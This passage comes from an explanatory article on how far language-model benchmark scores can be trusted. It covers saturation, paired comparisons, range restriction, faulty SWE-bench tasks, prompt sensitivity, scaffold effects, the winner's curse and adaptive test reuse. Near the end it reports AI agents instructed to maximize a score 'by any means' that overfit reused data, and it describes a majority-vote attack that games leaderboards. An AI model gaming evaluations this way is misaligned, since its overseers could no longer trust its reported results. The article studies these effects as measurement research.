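Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is modest and not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers analyzed all the factors together. They suggest that scores bunch together because developers repeatedly optimize against the same test, but acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the cause. Models also improve over the years for other reasons, and would eventually do well on an old test even if nobody optimized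 for it.

Test set size was the other consistent predictor, and larger sets were less saturated. At least part of this result follows from the index's formula, which includes the number of items. If the five models in the example still scored between 90% and 92% on a test of 10,000 items, the index would drop from 0.93 to 0.78. Larger tests do measure small gaps more precisely, so the advice to build them is sound, but the correlation doesn't show that models behave differently on large tests.

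Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between benchmarks with public and private test data, and they reject the hypothesis that keeping test data private slows saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the question. Even if private benchmarks saturated as often as the whole sample, there would be about a 1 in 14 chance that none of the four did, so finding no saturation among them would not have been convincing evidence that privacy helps.

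Other comparisons are hard to interpret because the groups differ in age. For example, the 40 benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also 20 months older on average. Models may exploit the faults, or people may have had longer to find them. The researchers say they can't determine the direction of the effect. They also relied on public leaderboards, many of which are out of date or leave out new models.

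### Comparing models question by question

Comparing answers question by question can sometimes separate models whose total scores look tied. If the models with 92% and 90% had answered different sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap would be 1.3 points, and a two-point lead could easily be luck. If they answered the same questions, the gap depends only on the questions that exactly one of them got right. If the first model alone is right on 30 questions and the second alone on 10, the standard error is about 0.6 points and the lead is more than three times that. If those counts are 60 and 40, the standard error is 1.0 points and the lead is borderline. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart from a leaderboard that publishes only totals.

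The general formula is

variance of the gap = variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × their covariance

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to do poorly on the same questions. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no new questions.

The benefit of comparing models question by question varies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems. For two models that each solve about half the problems, the smallest statistically significant gap is 11 points if the analyst ignores that both models answered the same questions, and 8 points if the analyst accounts for it. The gap falls to between 2 and 4 points if each model also answers every question many times and the analyst averages the results. Averaging removes the noise from a model giving different answers to the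 same question, which is much of the total, but not the noise from which questions the test's writers happened to choose.

Pairing alone made less difference in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), where Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Pairing gave much stronger evidence that the six were not all equal, but five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without it. After correction for the risk of false positives across 15 comparisons, only three did. An analyst who picks out the first and fifth models on a leaderboard to compare needs a similar correction.

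Questions that every top model gets right may still provide useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the way models solve easy items predicts how they do on harder ones. A language model compared pairs of transcripts, all of correct solutions, and judged which model was more capable. For 16 models released between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the predictions had less than a fifth of the error of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of earlier ones. That baseline is easy to beat, but scores alone can't do better when every model gets 100%. So models with the same score can differ substantially in ability, and some of the difference is visible in how they solve the problems.

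The method is not yet dependable. In mathematics and science it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten half-year periods tested, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. The researchers also measured ability with harder benchmark items, so they showed that the method can predict other benchmark results, but not that it can predict real-world performance. Pairing and averaging have the same limit, because they reduce the noise (E) but not the part of the score that is specific to the benchmark (S).

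### Weak correlations among strong models

Compression also makes it harder to check a benchmark in the most obvious way, by correlating its scores with an external measure. Suppose that across a wide range of models, scores on both have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 20 points, and their correlation is 0.80. On average, a model that scores one point higher on the benchmark then scores 0.8 points higher on the external measure. Individual models scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 12 points.

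If we keep only the top models, the standard deviation of their benchmark scores is 5. The line then predicts differences of about 0.8 × 5 = 4 points on the external measure, but the scatter is still 12. The correlation among these models is 4 / √(4² + 12²), or about 0.32. Each benchmark point still predicts a 0.8-point difference on the external measure, but the models' benchmark scores are closer together, so scatter accounts for most of the variation in their external scores.

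Psychologists call this range restriction and have a standard correction for it, which R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range. (Thorndike Case 2)* provides for users of the statistics language R. Run in the other direction, the formula is

narrow correlation = u × full correlation / √(1 − full² + u² × full²)

where u is the narrow standard deviation divided by the full one, here a quarter. The problem is familiar from university admissions, where researchers can only follow up the applicants who got in. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recalls that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it predicts the order of merit among the students it selected.

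A correlation of 0.32 among frontier models therefore doesn't show that the benchmark has stopped tracking its target. But the corrected figure of 0.80 can't simply be taken as the true correlation either. With ten models, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.79, and the correction magnifies the error. The correction also assumes that the same linear relation holds throughout the range. If scores are bunched because the models have hit a ceiling, that relation has broken down at the top, since two models can both score 100% while one is much better at the target.

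Range restriction alone can't turn a positive correlation negative. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of roughly +0.5 between two reasoning benchmarks, MATH and MuSR, across models of very different sizes, but −0.68 among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Something else must explain the reversal, perhaps a trade-off between the skills the two tests require. A correlation can also go undetected because the sample is too small. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a science test, over 34 models, and attributes the lack of a detectable link among the five oldest to their compressed coding scores. But those scores ran from 16.8% to 49.0%, which isn't much narrower than the later models' range of 42% to 81%, so having only five models is probably the bigger problem.

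A sensible precaution is to set aside benchmarks with tightly bunched scores before comparing rankings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a validity study of 56 benchmarks, excluded four on which the top model scored barely higher than the median model.

### Why a score might stop rising

At least four explanations can produce the same plateau.

The models may have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is good news if the benchmark was valid, because it means models can reliably do what its designers wanted to measure. In that case, the remaining errors should look like occasional slips, and the models should score similarly on new questions of the same kind.

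The benchmark may have too few questions at the right difficulty to separate the top models. Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates models' abilities and questions' difficulties together. It shows that a question is most informative about models that have an even chance of getting it right (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026). In the standard version of the method, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. A question that a model gets right 99% of the time therefore gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as one it gets right half the time. A benchmark with 1,000 questions may have only 50 that help to separate the best models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes the same argument formally and points out that questions every model fails don't help either.

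Even hard tests can have this problem. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyzes the answers of 29 models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The questions separated models of middling ability well but measured the strongest ones much less precisely. If this imprecision is why top scores have bunched together, adding harder questions should spread them out again.

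The models may also have learned from much the same data. Wang suspects this is why models with similar total scores tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Models with the same gaps in knowledge will stop improving at the same score, possibly well short of mastery, until somebody trains one differently. Test questions in the training data can also raise all the scores together.

Finally, the questions may be faulty. Errors in the answer key cap every model's score at the same level, however good the models are. Shared mistakes can come from either faulty questions or shared training data, so somebody has to check the questions to find out which.

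### Faulty tasks in two coding benchmarks

OpenAI has done that for two of the most widely used coding benchmarks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved these 138 in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82).

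Many of the tests were too strict. In one task, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. Another task described one bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others. If no model could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which is close enough to 80.9% for faulty tasks to explain most of the plateau.

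Flawed tests can't fully explain the bunching, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen the benchmark's material in training. OpenAI's audit was also likely to find tests that reject good code and unlikely to find tests that accept bad code, because it covered tasks that a model often failed. METR's maintainers, who rejected many patches that had passed the tests, were better placed to notice tests that accept bad code.

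OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, so there was no plateau to suggest a problem. But in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. Its automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249.

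This time the audit found some faults that lower scores and others that raise them. Overly strict tests and vague descriptions make models fail tasks they have in effect solved. Tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass, and the engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark.

Models must be passing some of the broken tasks to score this high. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points must come from broken tasks. With the engineers' higher count, at least 14 points must. Some of those passes may be good solutions to badly written tasks, and others may be incomplete work that the tests failed to catch. The total score doesn't show how many are of each kind, or whether the faults raise a model's score more than they lower it.

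Faulty tasks are a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but OpenAI's evidence doesn't establish its conclusion that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world software development. That would require comparing successive models on an external measure and finding little or no improvement.

Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that saturation does not prove a benchmark invalid but does weaken inferences from small score differences. A buyer shouldn't choose between two models because one scores 99.2% and the other 98.2%. It is still informative that both score about 99%, but an external measure is needed to tell whether those scores overstate the models' ability. Such a measure might instead show that the benchmark understates their progress, since models can keep getting better at real mathematics while their scores stay near 100%.

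## What does it show when a score changes with the wording of the prompt?

A small lead on a benchmark may also depend on how the evaluator phrased the questions. Prompt sensitivity is a change in score when a question's wording or format changes but its content does not, such as when a dash replaces the colon after the word "Answer". A score can vary widely across prompts and still be right on average, so the meaning of prompt sensitivity depends on the kind of change researchers found. It doesn't by itself prove that benchmark scores mean little, though critics often cite it as proof because a model's mathematical ability shouldn't depend on punctuation.

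### How researchers measure it

The basic method is to keep the questions fixed, present them in several equivalent ways and compare the scores. Researchers might reword the instructions, reorder the answer options, label them with numbers instead of letters, or change the worked examples that come before the question. When testing agents, they can also swap the software that gives the model its tools.

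*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses a grammar to define which prompt formats are equivalent. Each field in a prompt has a label (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon) and text. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and labels and differ only in details such as separators, spacing and capital letters. The researchers tried 10 random formats on each of 53 tasks and reported the spread, the best accuracy minus the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

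People still quote the 76-point spread, but it is an extreme case from a small 2023 model. A spread over 10 formats also isn't comparable with one over 30, because adding formats can widen the spread but never narrow it. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem.

Sclar and colleagues also checked whether the prompt format changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals. A lead can therefore pass a significance test that accounts only for the choice of questions and still reverse in another format.

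### Results for newer models

Trivial changes to the prompt still affect the scores of later models. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in the prompt, trying 30 different ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this moved the scores of three small open models by 18 to 29 points, and the choice of character could put any of the models in first place. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

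GPT-4o's spread of 45.6 points makes it look more erratic than it was. Its scores averaged 69.3% over all the characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8, and the question mark alone accounted for more than half of the variance.

In *Brittlebench*, the broadest recent test, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and confirmed that nearly all the altered versions kept the information needed to answer. The table gives the average drop in score across the six benchmarks, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind.

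| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing, split words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial models are about as sensitive to changes in the prompt as open ones. That is fair for typos, but Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest average drop of the eight models they tested, at 2.6 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not represent its performance with more reasoning. Both models date from 2025, so their results may not carry over to current models.

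A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but a case counts even if only two nearly tied models trade places. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows how this happens. Across 15 models, the prompt's typical effect on a model's overall score was about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Some models in the middle still moved several places, because a change of 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 was enough to pass their neighbors. The strong models stayed clearly ahead of the weak ones with every prompt.

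### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Some of this sensitivity may come from how evaluators score answers. One common method searches the model's text for an answer in a fixed form and marks anything else wrong. Another generates no text and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next word. If the prompt makes the model likely to start with a full sentence, all four probabilities may be tiny, in which case the largest is weak evidence of whether the model can answer the question.

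Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompt. They scored the answers with the usual methods and again with a second language model, which judged whether each response matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across prompts was 28 points under the usual scoring and 0.5 points under the judge. For four of the models, the average correlation between the rankings from different prompts rose from 0.30 under the usual scoring to 0.92 under the judge.

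Replacing rules with a judge isn't always necessary. For the competition problems in MATH, the rule-based scorer accepts equivalent algebraic expressions, and the rankings were already stable (0.96 with either method).

Other studies have found the same fault in specific benchmarks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested five prompts on MMLU, one of which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses to that prompt ran on until they hit the length limit. With that prompt excluded, the choice of prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would raise that share to 70%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found a template with a literal placeholder where the answer should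 go. Four of ten models gave invalid responses, with some returning nothing and one copying the placeholder. All four gave valid answers once the auditors removed the placeholder.

Rigid scoring also penalizes some models much more than others. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), fixed rules failed to find an answer in 47.4% of Llama 3 3B's responses to MMLU-Pro, compared with 1.3% for Gemma 3 27B. Some of those responses may have contained no answer, but when they did contain one, the score understated what the model knew, and S, the part of the score specific to the benchmark, was negative.

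But better scoring doesn't remove all of the effect. Even with the judge, the four open models' rankings on GPQA Diamond had an average correlation of only 0.50 across prompts. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 27% of the questions, and almost half of those from GPQA Diamond, the model was right under some of the 12 prompts and wrong under others. Hua and colleagues take the consistent results on the other 73% as a sign of robustness.

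A judge's verdicts can also change with the wording of its own prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that no wording did best on every dataset and that wordings with nearly the same meaning didn't reliably produce the same verdicts. It explains earlier, more reassuring results by arguing that totals can be similar even when individual verdicts differ. Hua and colleagues' judges had an easier task than most, since they only had to compare a response with a known answer. When Messing analyzed a safety benchmark, where judges must decide whether a response is acceptable, differences involving the judges made up 73% of the variance.

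Vague prompts also make scores vary with wording. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared minimal prompts with clearer ones that state the task and list the permitted answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy typically varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts and by 2 to 3 across the clear ones. The models were small, and the clear prompts did worse on some text classification tasks, so clear instructions only partly solve the problem. Similarly, when Su and colleagues told one model which character separated the examples, its MMLU score rose by 14 points.

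### Why only some of the variation reorders models

A model's score under a particular prompt has several parts:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + model-by-prompt interaction + noise

The prompt effect is common to all models, as when confusing instructions cost every model ten points. The interaction is whatever a prompt does to one model beyond what it does to the others. Here is an invented example without noise:

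| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 80 | 78 | +2 |
| Prompt 2 | 70 | 68 | +2 |
| Prompt 3 | 75 | 78 | −3 |

Going from prompt 1 to prompt 2 lowers both scores by ten points, so A's lead stays the same. Prompt 3 lowers A's score by five points and leaves B's unchanged, so the order changes. Noise can also reorder models, but adding questions and repeating runs reduces it. Neither reduces the interaction between model and prompt as long as every run uses the same prompt. On a benchmark with one fixed prompt, the interaction is therefore part of S, even though an evaluator who varied the prompt could treat it as random error.

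Now suppose that A is better than B by 2 points on average, and that the difference has a standard deviation of 4 points across prompts. If the differences follow a normal distribution, zero is half a standard deviation below the average, and a single randomly chosen prompt will put B ahead about 31% of the time. Averaging over 20 prompts cuts the standard error to 4/√20, or about 0.9 points, and the chance of picking the wrong leader to about 1%. This only works if the prompts are a fair sample. Twenty prompts that all demand an answer in JSON will all favor the model that is better at JSON. (An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports only the best score has a different problem, which is selection.)

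Adding questions without adding prompts can make confidence intervals less reliable. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, but used language models as judges in place of the voters. When one judge scored 2,000 matches under one prompt, the 95% confidence intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. The extra matches had narrowed the interval around the result for that particular judge and prompt.

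Estimates of how much prompts matter differ widely because they are shares of different quantities. Romanou and colleagues attribute to the prompt roughly half of the variance in whether individual answers are right or wrong for most open models, and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and couldn't separate the prompt's effect from random variation between runs. Messing's figure for MMLU was 2.7%, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% under the four sound prompts. That figure is a share of the variance in the average score, in a design that already averages over those prompts.

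Rewording a prompt can change many individual answers while barely changing the total score. On a 1,000-question test, a model might always get 600 questions right, always get 200 wrong, and answer each of the other 200 correctly with half of the prompts. The prompt then accounts for 24% of the variance in individual answers. But if those 200 answers change independently of each other, the standard deviation of the total score across prompts is only 0.7 percentage points.

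Some studies find little cause for concern. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three common prompting strategies and found that prompts contributed little variance compared with other sources, even when the interaction between prompt and model was included. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) found that 100 versions of the prompt were enough for stable rankings on the subjects it tested, but the rankings differed between subjects.

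### Agents and the software around them

An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold (also called a harness), the software that tracks the task, gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Messing, who treats scaffolds as another kind of prompt, reanalyzed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals, which count only the variation between reruns, separate four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Messing's intervals, which also account for the scaffold and the choice of tasks, separate none of them.

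Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, split the variation on agent leaderboards into parts due to tasks, models, scaffolds and their interactions. Their main data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 attempts across nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. For one benchmark, the reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(task × model)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

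where V is a variance, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. Scaffolds that help every model equally don't appear in the formula, because they don't change the order.

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t. It doesn't change V(model × scaffold)/s, so it stops helping once that term dominates. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking from 0.148 to only 0.153. By the same formula, also doubling the number of scaffolds would raise it to about 0.27. Unlimited tasks would add no more than about 0.10 to reliability on any of the nine benchmarks.

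The same leaderboards rank combinations of model and scaffold more reliably than they rank models alone. Hardy and colleagues found reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark for the combinations, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for the models. A company that will deploy a particular model in a particular scaffold can therefore trust the ranking much more than someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

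The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For example, one measure of how consistently models rank across scaffolds was 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The general advice to spend money on whatever causes the most uncertainty is better supported, since it follows from the formula. For ranking models across many kinds of agent work, this meant using more benchmarks. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

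### When prompt sensitivity amounts to divergence

A score that moves by three points between equivalent prompts is imprecise, and a careful evaluator will report a wider margin of error. If the models also change order, the ranking depends on the procedure, and anyone who cites it should name the prompt and the scaffold. Neither finding shows that scores diverge from real-world performance, because both compare the benchmark only with other versions of itself. Prompt wording causes a divergence only if the benchmark's prompts differ from the ones people use in practice in a way that changes the results.

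Showing this takes a sample of real use, including how common each kind of prompt is. Suppose a model does as follows (the numbers are invented):

| How people write the question | Share of real use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As in the benchmark | 70% | 85% |
| With typos | 25% | 80% |
| With stray quotation marks | 5% | 65% |

The model's accuracy in real use is 0.70 × 85 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.05 × 65, or about 83%, so the benchmark overstates it by about two points. Weighting the three formats equally would give a gap of eight points, and using only the worst format would give a gap of 20.

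Romanou and colleagues argue that benchmarks with clean prompts can overestimate performance because real users make mistakes. This is plausible, but they generated the typos and stray characters themselves and didn't measure how often users produce them. Real prompts could also be better than the benchmark's. More specific prompts raised average scores in *MÖVE*, and people who use a model every day may learn to write them. Likewise, a benchmark that runs every agent in a plain scaffold could understate what customers get from a product built around the model.

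The medical trial discussed earlier comes closer to real use, because Raman and colleagues could estimate how much worse the models did with messages from members of the public. But people often left out important facts, so the drop isn't purely an effect of wording.

Rewriting a benchmark's questions in realistic wording would isolate the gap due to phrasing. It would miss other gaps, since it reuses the benchmark's items and often its grader, and it wouldn't show why the wording affects the score. Ulurmak and Kurban accept prompt sensitivity as a reason to test for a Goodhart's law failure, but not as a diagnosis of one. A model may do best in a benchmark's usual format because its developer tuned it on that format, or just because the format is common on the web.

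## How much does repeatedly choosing the best scorer inflate results?

Developers usually try many prompts, training settings and checkpoints, then report the version that scored best. This often gives them a better system, but it also inflates the score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The best of several noisy scores tends to overstate true performance because it is partly due to luck, which won't carry over to new questions.

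Many machine learning researchers choose settings on the same data they use to report results, although textbooks tell them not to. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives several examples from well-known projects. In one, the developers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, kept whichever checkpoint did best on a set of questions and then reported its score on the same questions.

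### The best of twenty equal variants

Suppose a developer makes 20 variants of a model, all equally good, and tests each on a benchmark with a standard error of 2 points. If the noise is normal and independent, the chance that one variant's error is below z standard errors is Φ(z), the area under the bell curve to the left of z. The chance that all 20 errors are below z is Φ(z)²⁰, which reaches one half at about z = 1.82. So half the time, the winner's score is at least 1.82 standard errors too high. The average is

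expected error of the winner = ∫ z · 20 φ(z) Φ(z)¹⁹ dz ≈ 1.87 standard errors

where φ is the height of the bell curve. On this benchmark, the winner will score about 3.7 points too high on average, although it is no better than the other 19 variants.

| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard errors too high | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

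Testing 1,000 variants instead of 20 less than doubles the inflation. Benchmark size usually matters more, since quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error and therefore the inflation.

In practice the inflation is often smaller than the table's figures, because the variants answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every variant's score, so it gives none of them an advantage. If the correlation between the variants' errors is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, from 3.7 points to 1.9.

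### How much of the winner's lead is real

Variants usually differ in ability too, so some of the winner's lead is real. Take 20 variants that differ in all three parts of B = T + S + E (the part shared with the target, the part specific to the benchmark, and noise). Suppose the parts are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the benchmark score is √3, or 1.73 points, and the winner leads the average variant by 1.87 × 1.73 = 3.2 points. Each part contributes to that lead in proportion to its variance, so

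expected gain in T = 1.87 × V(T) / √(V(T) + V(S) + V(E)) = 1.87 / √3 ≈ 1.1 points

and the gains in S and E are the same size.

| Where the developer measures the winner | Parts included | Lead over the average variant |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark used to choose it | T + S + E | 3.2 points |
| Fresh questions of the same kind | T + S | 2.2 points |
| The target | T | 1.1 points |

Retesting the winner on fresh questions removes the effect of luck, because the new noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. The part of S that works on any question of that kind, such as skill with the benchmark's answer format, remains. A developer who runs this test will see the winner's lead shrink from 3.2 points to 2.2 and may think that the remaining lead is real, but only half of it is, and it takes an external measure to detect the half that isn't.

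A bigger benchmark doesn't solve this either. Unlimited questions would remove the noise and help the developer choose a slightly better model. But that model would lead by 2.6 points on the benchmark and 1.3 on the target, so the benchmark would still show twice the real gain.

This result depends on the equal variances, which are invented. If the variants had a standard deviation of 3 points in S and 1 point in T, the winner would lead by 6.2 points on the benchmark and 0.6 on the target. In all these cases, though, the winner beats the average variant on the target.

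### When earlier scores guide later choices

So far, the developer has chosen all the variants before testing any of them. Real developers look at the scores and then decide what to try next. Researchers call this adaptive reuse, and it can inflate scores much more.

Someone who knows nothing about a subject could submit 400 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the best set would score about 55%. If they then took the roughly 200 sets that scored above 50% and submitted the most common answer to each question, they would score about 64%, though the same method would get 50% on new questions. Each set that did better than chance contains a little information about the answer key, and the majority vote combines this information. Keeping the answer key secret doesn't prevent this, because the scores alone reveal enough.

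Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied the general problem in 2015. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) summarizes this line of theory's results on how many questions a test needs to keep k scores accurate. If the developer chooses all the submissions in advance, the number of questions grows like log k, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles it. If each submission can depend on earlier scores, the number grows like √k in the worst case, so the same increase in submissions requires ten times as many questions.

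In practice, reusing test sets has inflated results less than the worst case allows. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of over 100 competitions on Kaggle, a data science site, that found little evidence of severe overfitting. They also cite replications in which models' progress largely held up on newly collected images. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt suggested a reason in 2015. A leaderboard only has to track the best score so far, so it can withhold feedback unless a submission clearly beats the record. Under this rule, which they named the Ladder, the required test size again grows like log k. Researchers who ignore everything except clear improvements on the record are in effect already following the rule.

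The Ladder works because silence tells the developer very little. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter version in which the developer learns only whether each submission set a new record. With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million possible histories that end in a seventh record. Each history leads to one model, so a guarantee has to cover 14 million models instead of one. For a test of n questions, the bound on the error is

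√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where N is the number of possible histories and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Because N is inside a logarithm, the bound on a 5,000-question test rises only from 2.4 points at the first record to 4.7 at the seventh.

Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling. Agents that learned only whether they had set a record did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw the full score. Even the agents that saw the full score performed similarly on held-out data and on the data reused to score them. To test whether their setup could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the reused examples themselves and told them to maximize the score by any means. For 38 of the 102 records these agents set, the score on the reused data was more than 10% better than on held-out data. So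 the earlier agents probably avoided overfitting because of how they searched and what they could see.

#### Leaderboards with many scores

Allouah and Duchi show that the Ladder's protection can fail when a leaderboard reports several scores. A benchmark with separate scores for coding, mathematics and safety can rank submissions in many ways, depending on how much weight a user gives each. A submission that isn't best overall may be best under some weighting, so the leaderboard reveals new information for many more submissions. They prove that for a fixed number of criteria, the required test size still grows like log k. But if the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the required size again grows like √k.

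They also attacked stored results from four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Every submission was a random rule for sending each question to one of two models. The leaderboard either announced new records in the overall score or released the separate task scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. After thousands of submissions, the attacker built a final rule by majority vote, as in the random-answers example.

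A trial produced a false winner if the final rule came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this happened in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% with task scores. On HELM Lite, the rate was 0.8% with overall scores and 99.2% with task scores. The final rule never came first on the held-out questions.

These are deliberate attacks with 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Their result is mainly a reason not to assume that benchmarks with many scores will survive years of reuse, even if old benchmarks with a single score have.

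### 36,000 models and a small effect

Two experiments from October 2026 measured the inflation directly and got very different answers. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five tasks, two in image or signal classification and three in language. For each task, they did 30 runs with each of eight kinds of model, using a new split of the data every time. In each run, they trained the model 30 times with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. They picked a winner twice, once by validation score, as textbooks recommend, and once by test score, then compared the two winners' test scores. The two winners should do about equally well on new data, so the difference is mostly inflation.

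The average inflation ranged from 0.08 points for one model on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 to 2.81 points for a small language model on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In 35 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation of the model's score between runs.

The rankings hardly changed when the researchers tuned all eight models on the test set instead of the validation set, because this raised all the scores by similar amounts. On three tasks the rankings were identical. On each of the other two, one pair of neighboring models swapped places, but the two were too close to tell apart.

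But when Fregonara and colleagues gave only one model the advantage, tuning it on the test set and comparing it with rivals tuned on the validation set, 18 of the 40 models moved up the ranking. A leaderboard can therefore still rank models correctly when every developer follows a bad practice, but give the wrong order when only some do.

The CIFAR-10 results provide little support for the finding about rankings, because the eight models' scores were so far apart that even unfair tuning barely reordered them. The experiment also tuned by random search, which doesn't use earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from previous attempts could overfit more.

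### Self-improvement on sixteen questions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model sees some of its failures and writes four new versions of its instructions. A program scores them on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The loop runs for up to 20 rounds and uses the same questions each time. Hu and Tang measured true performance on 600 questions that the loop never used.

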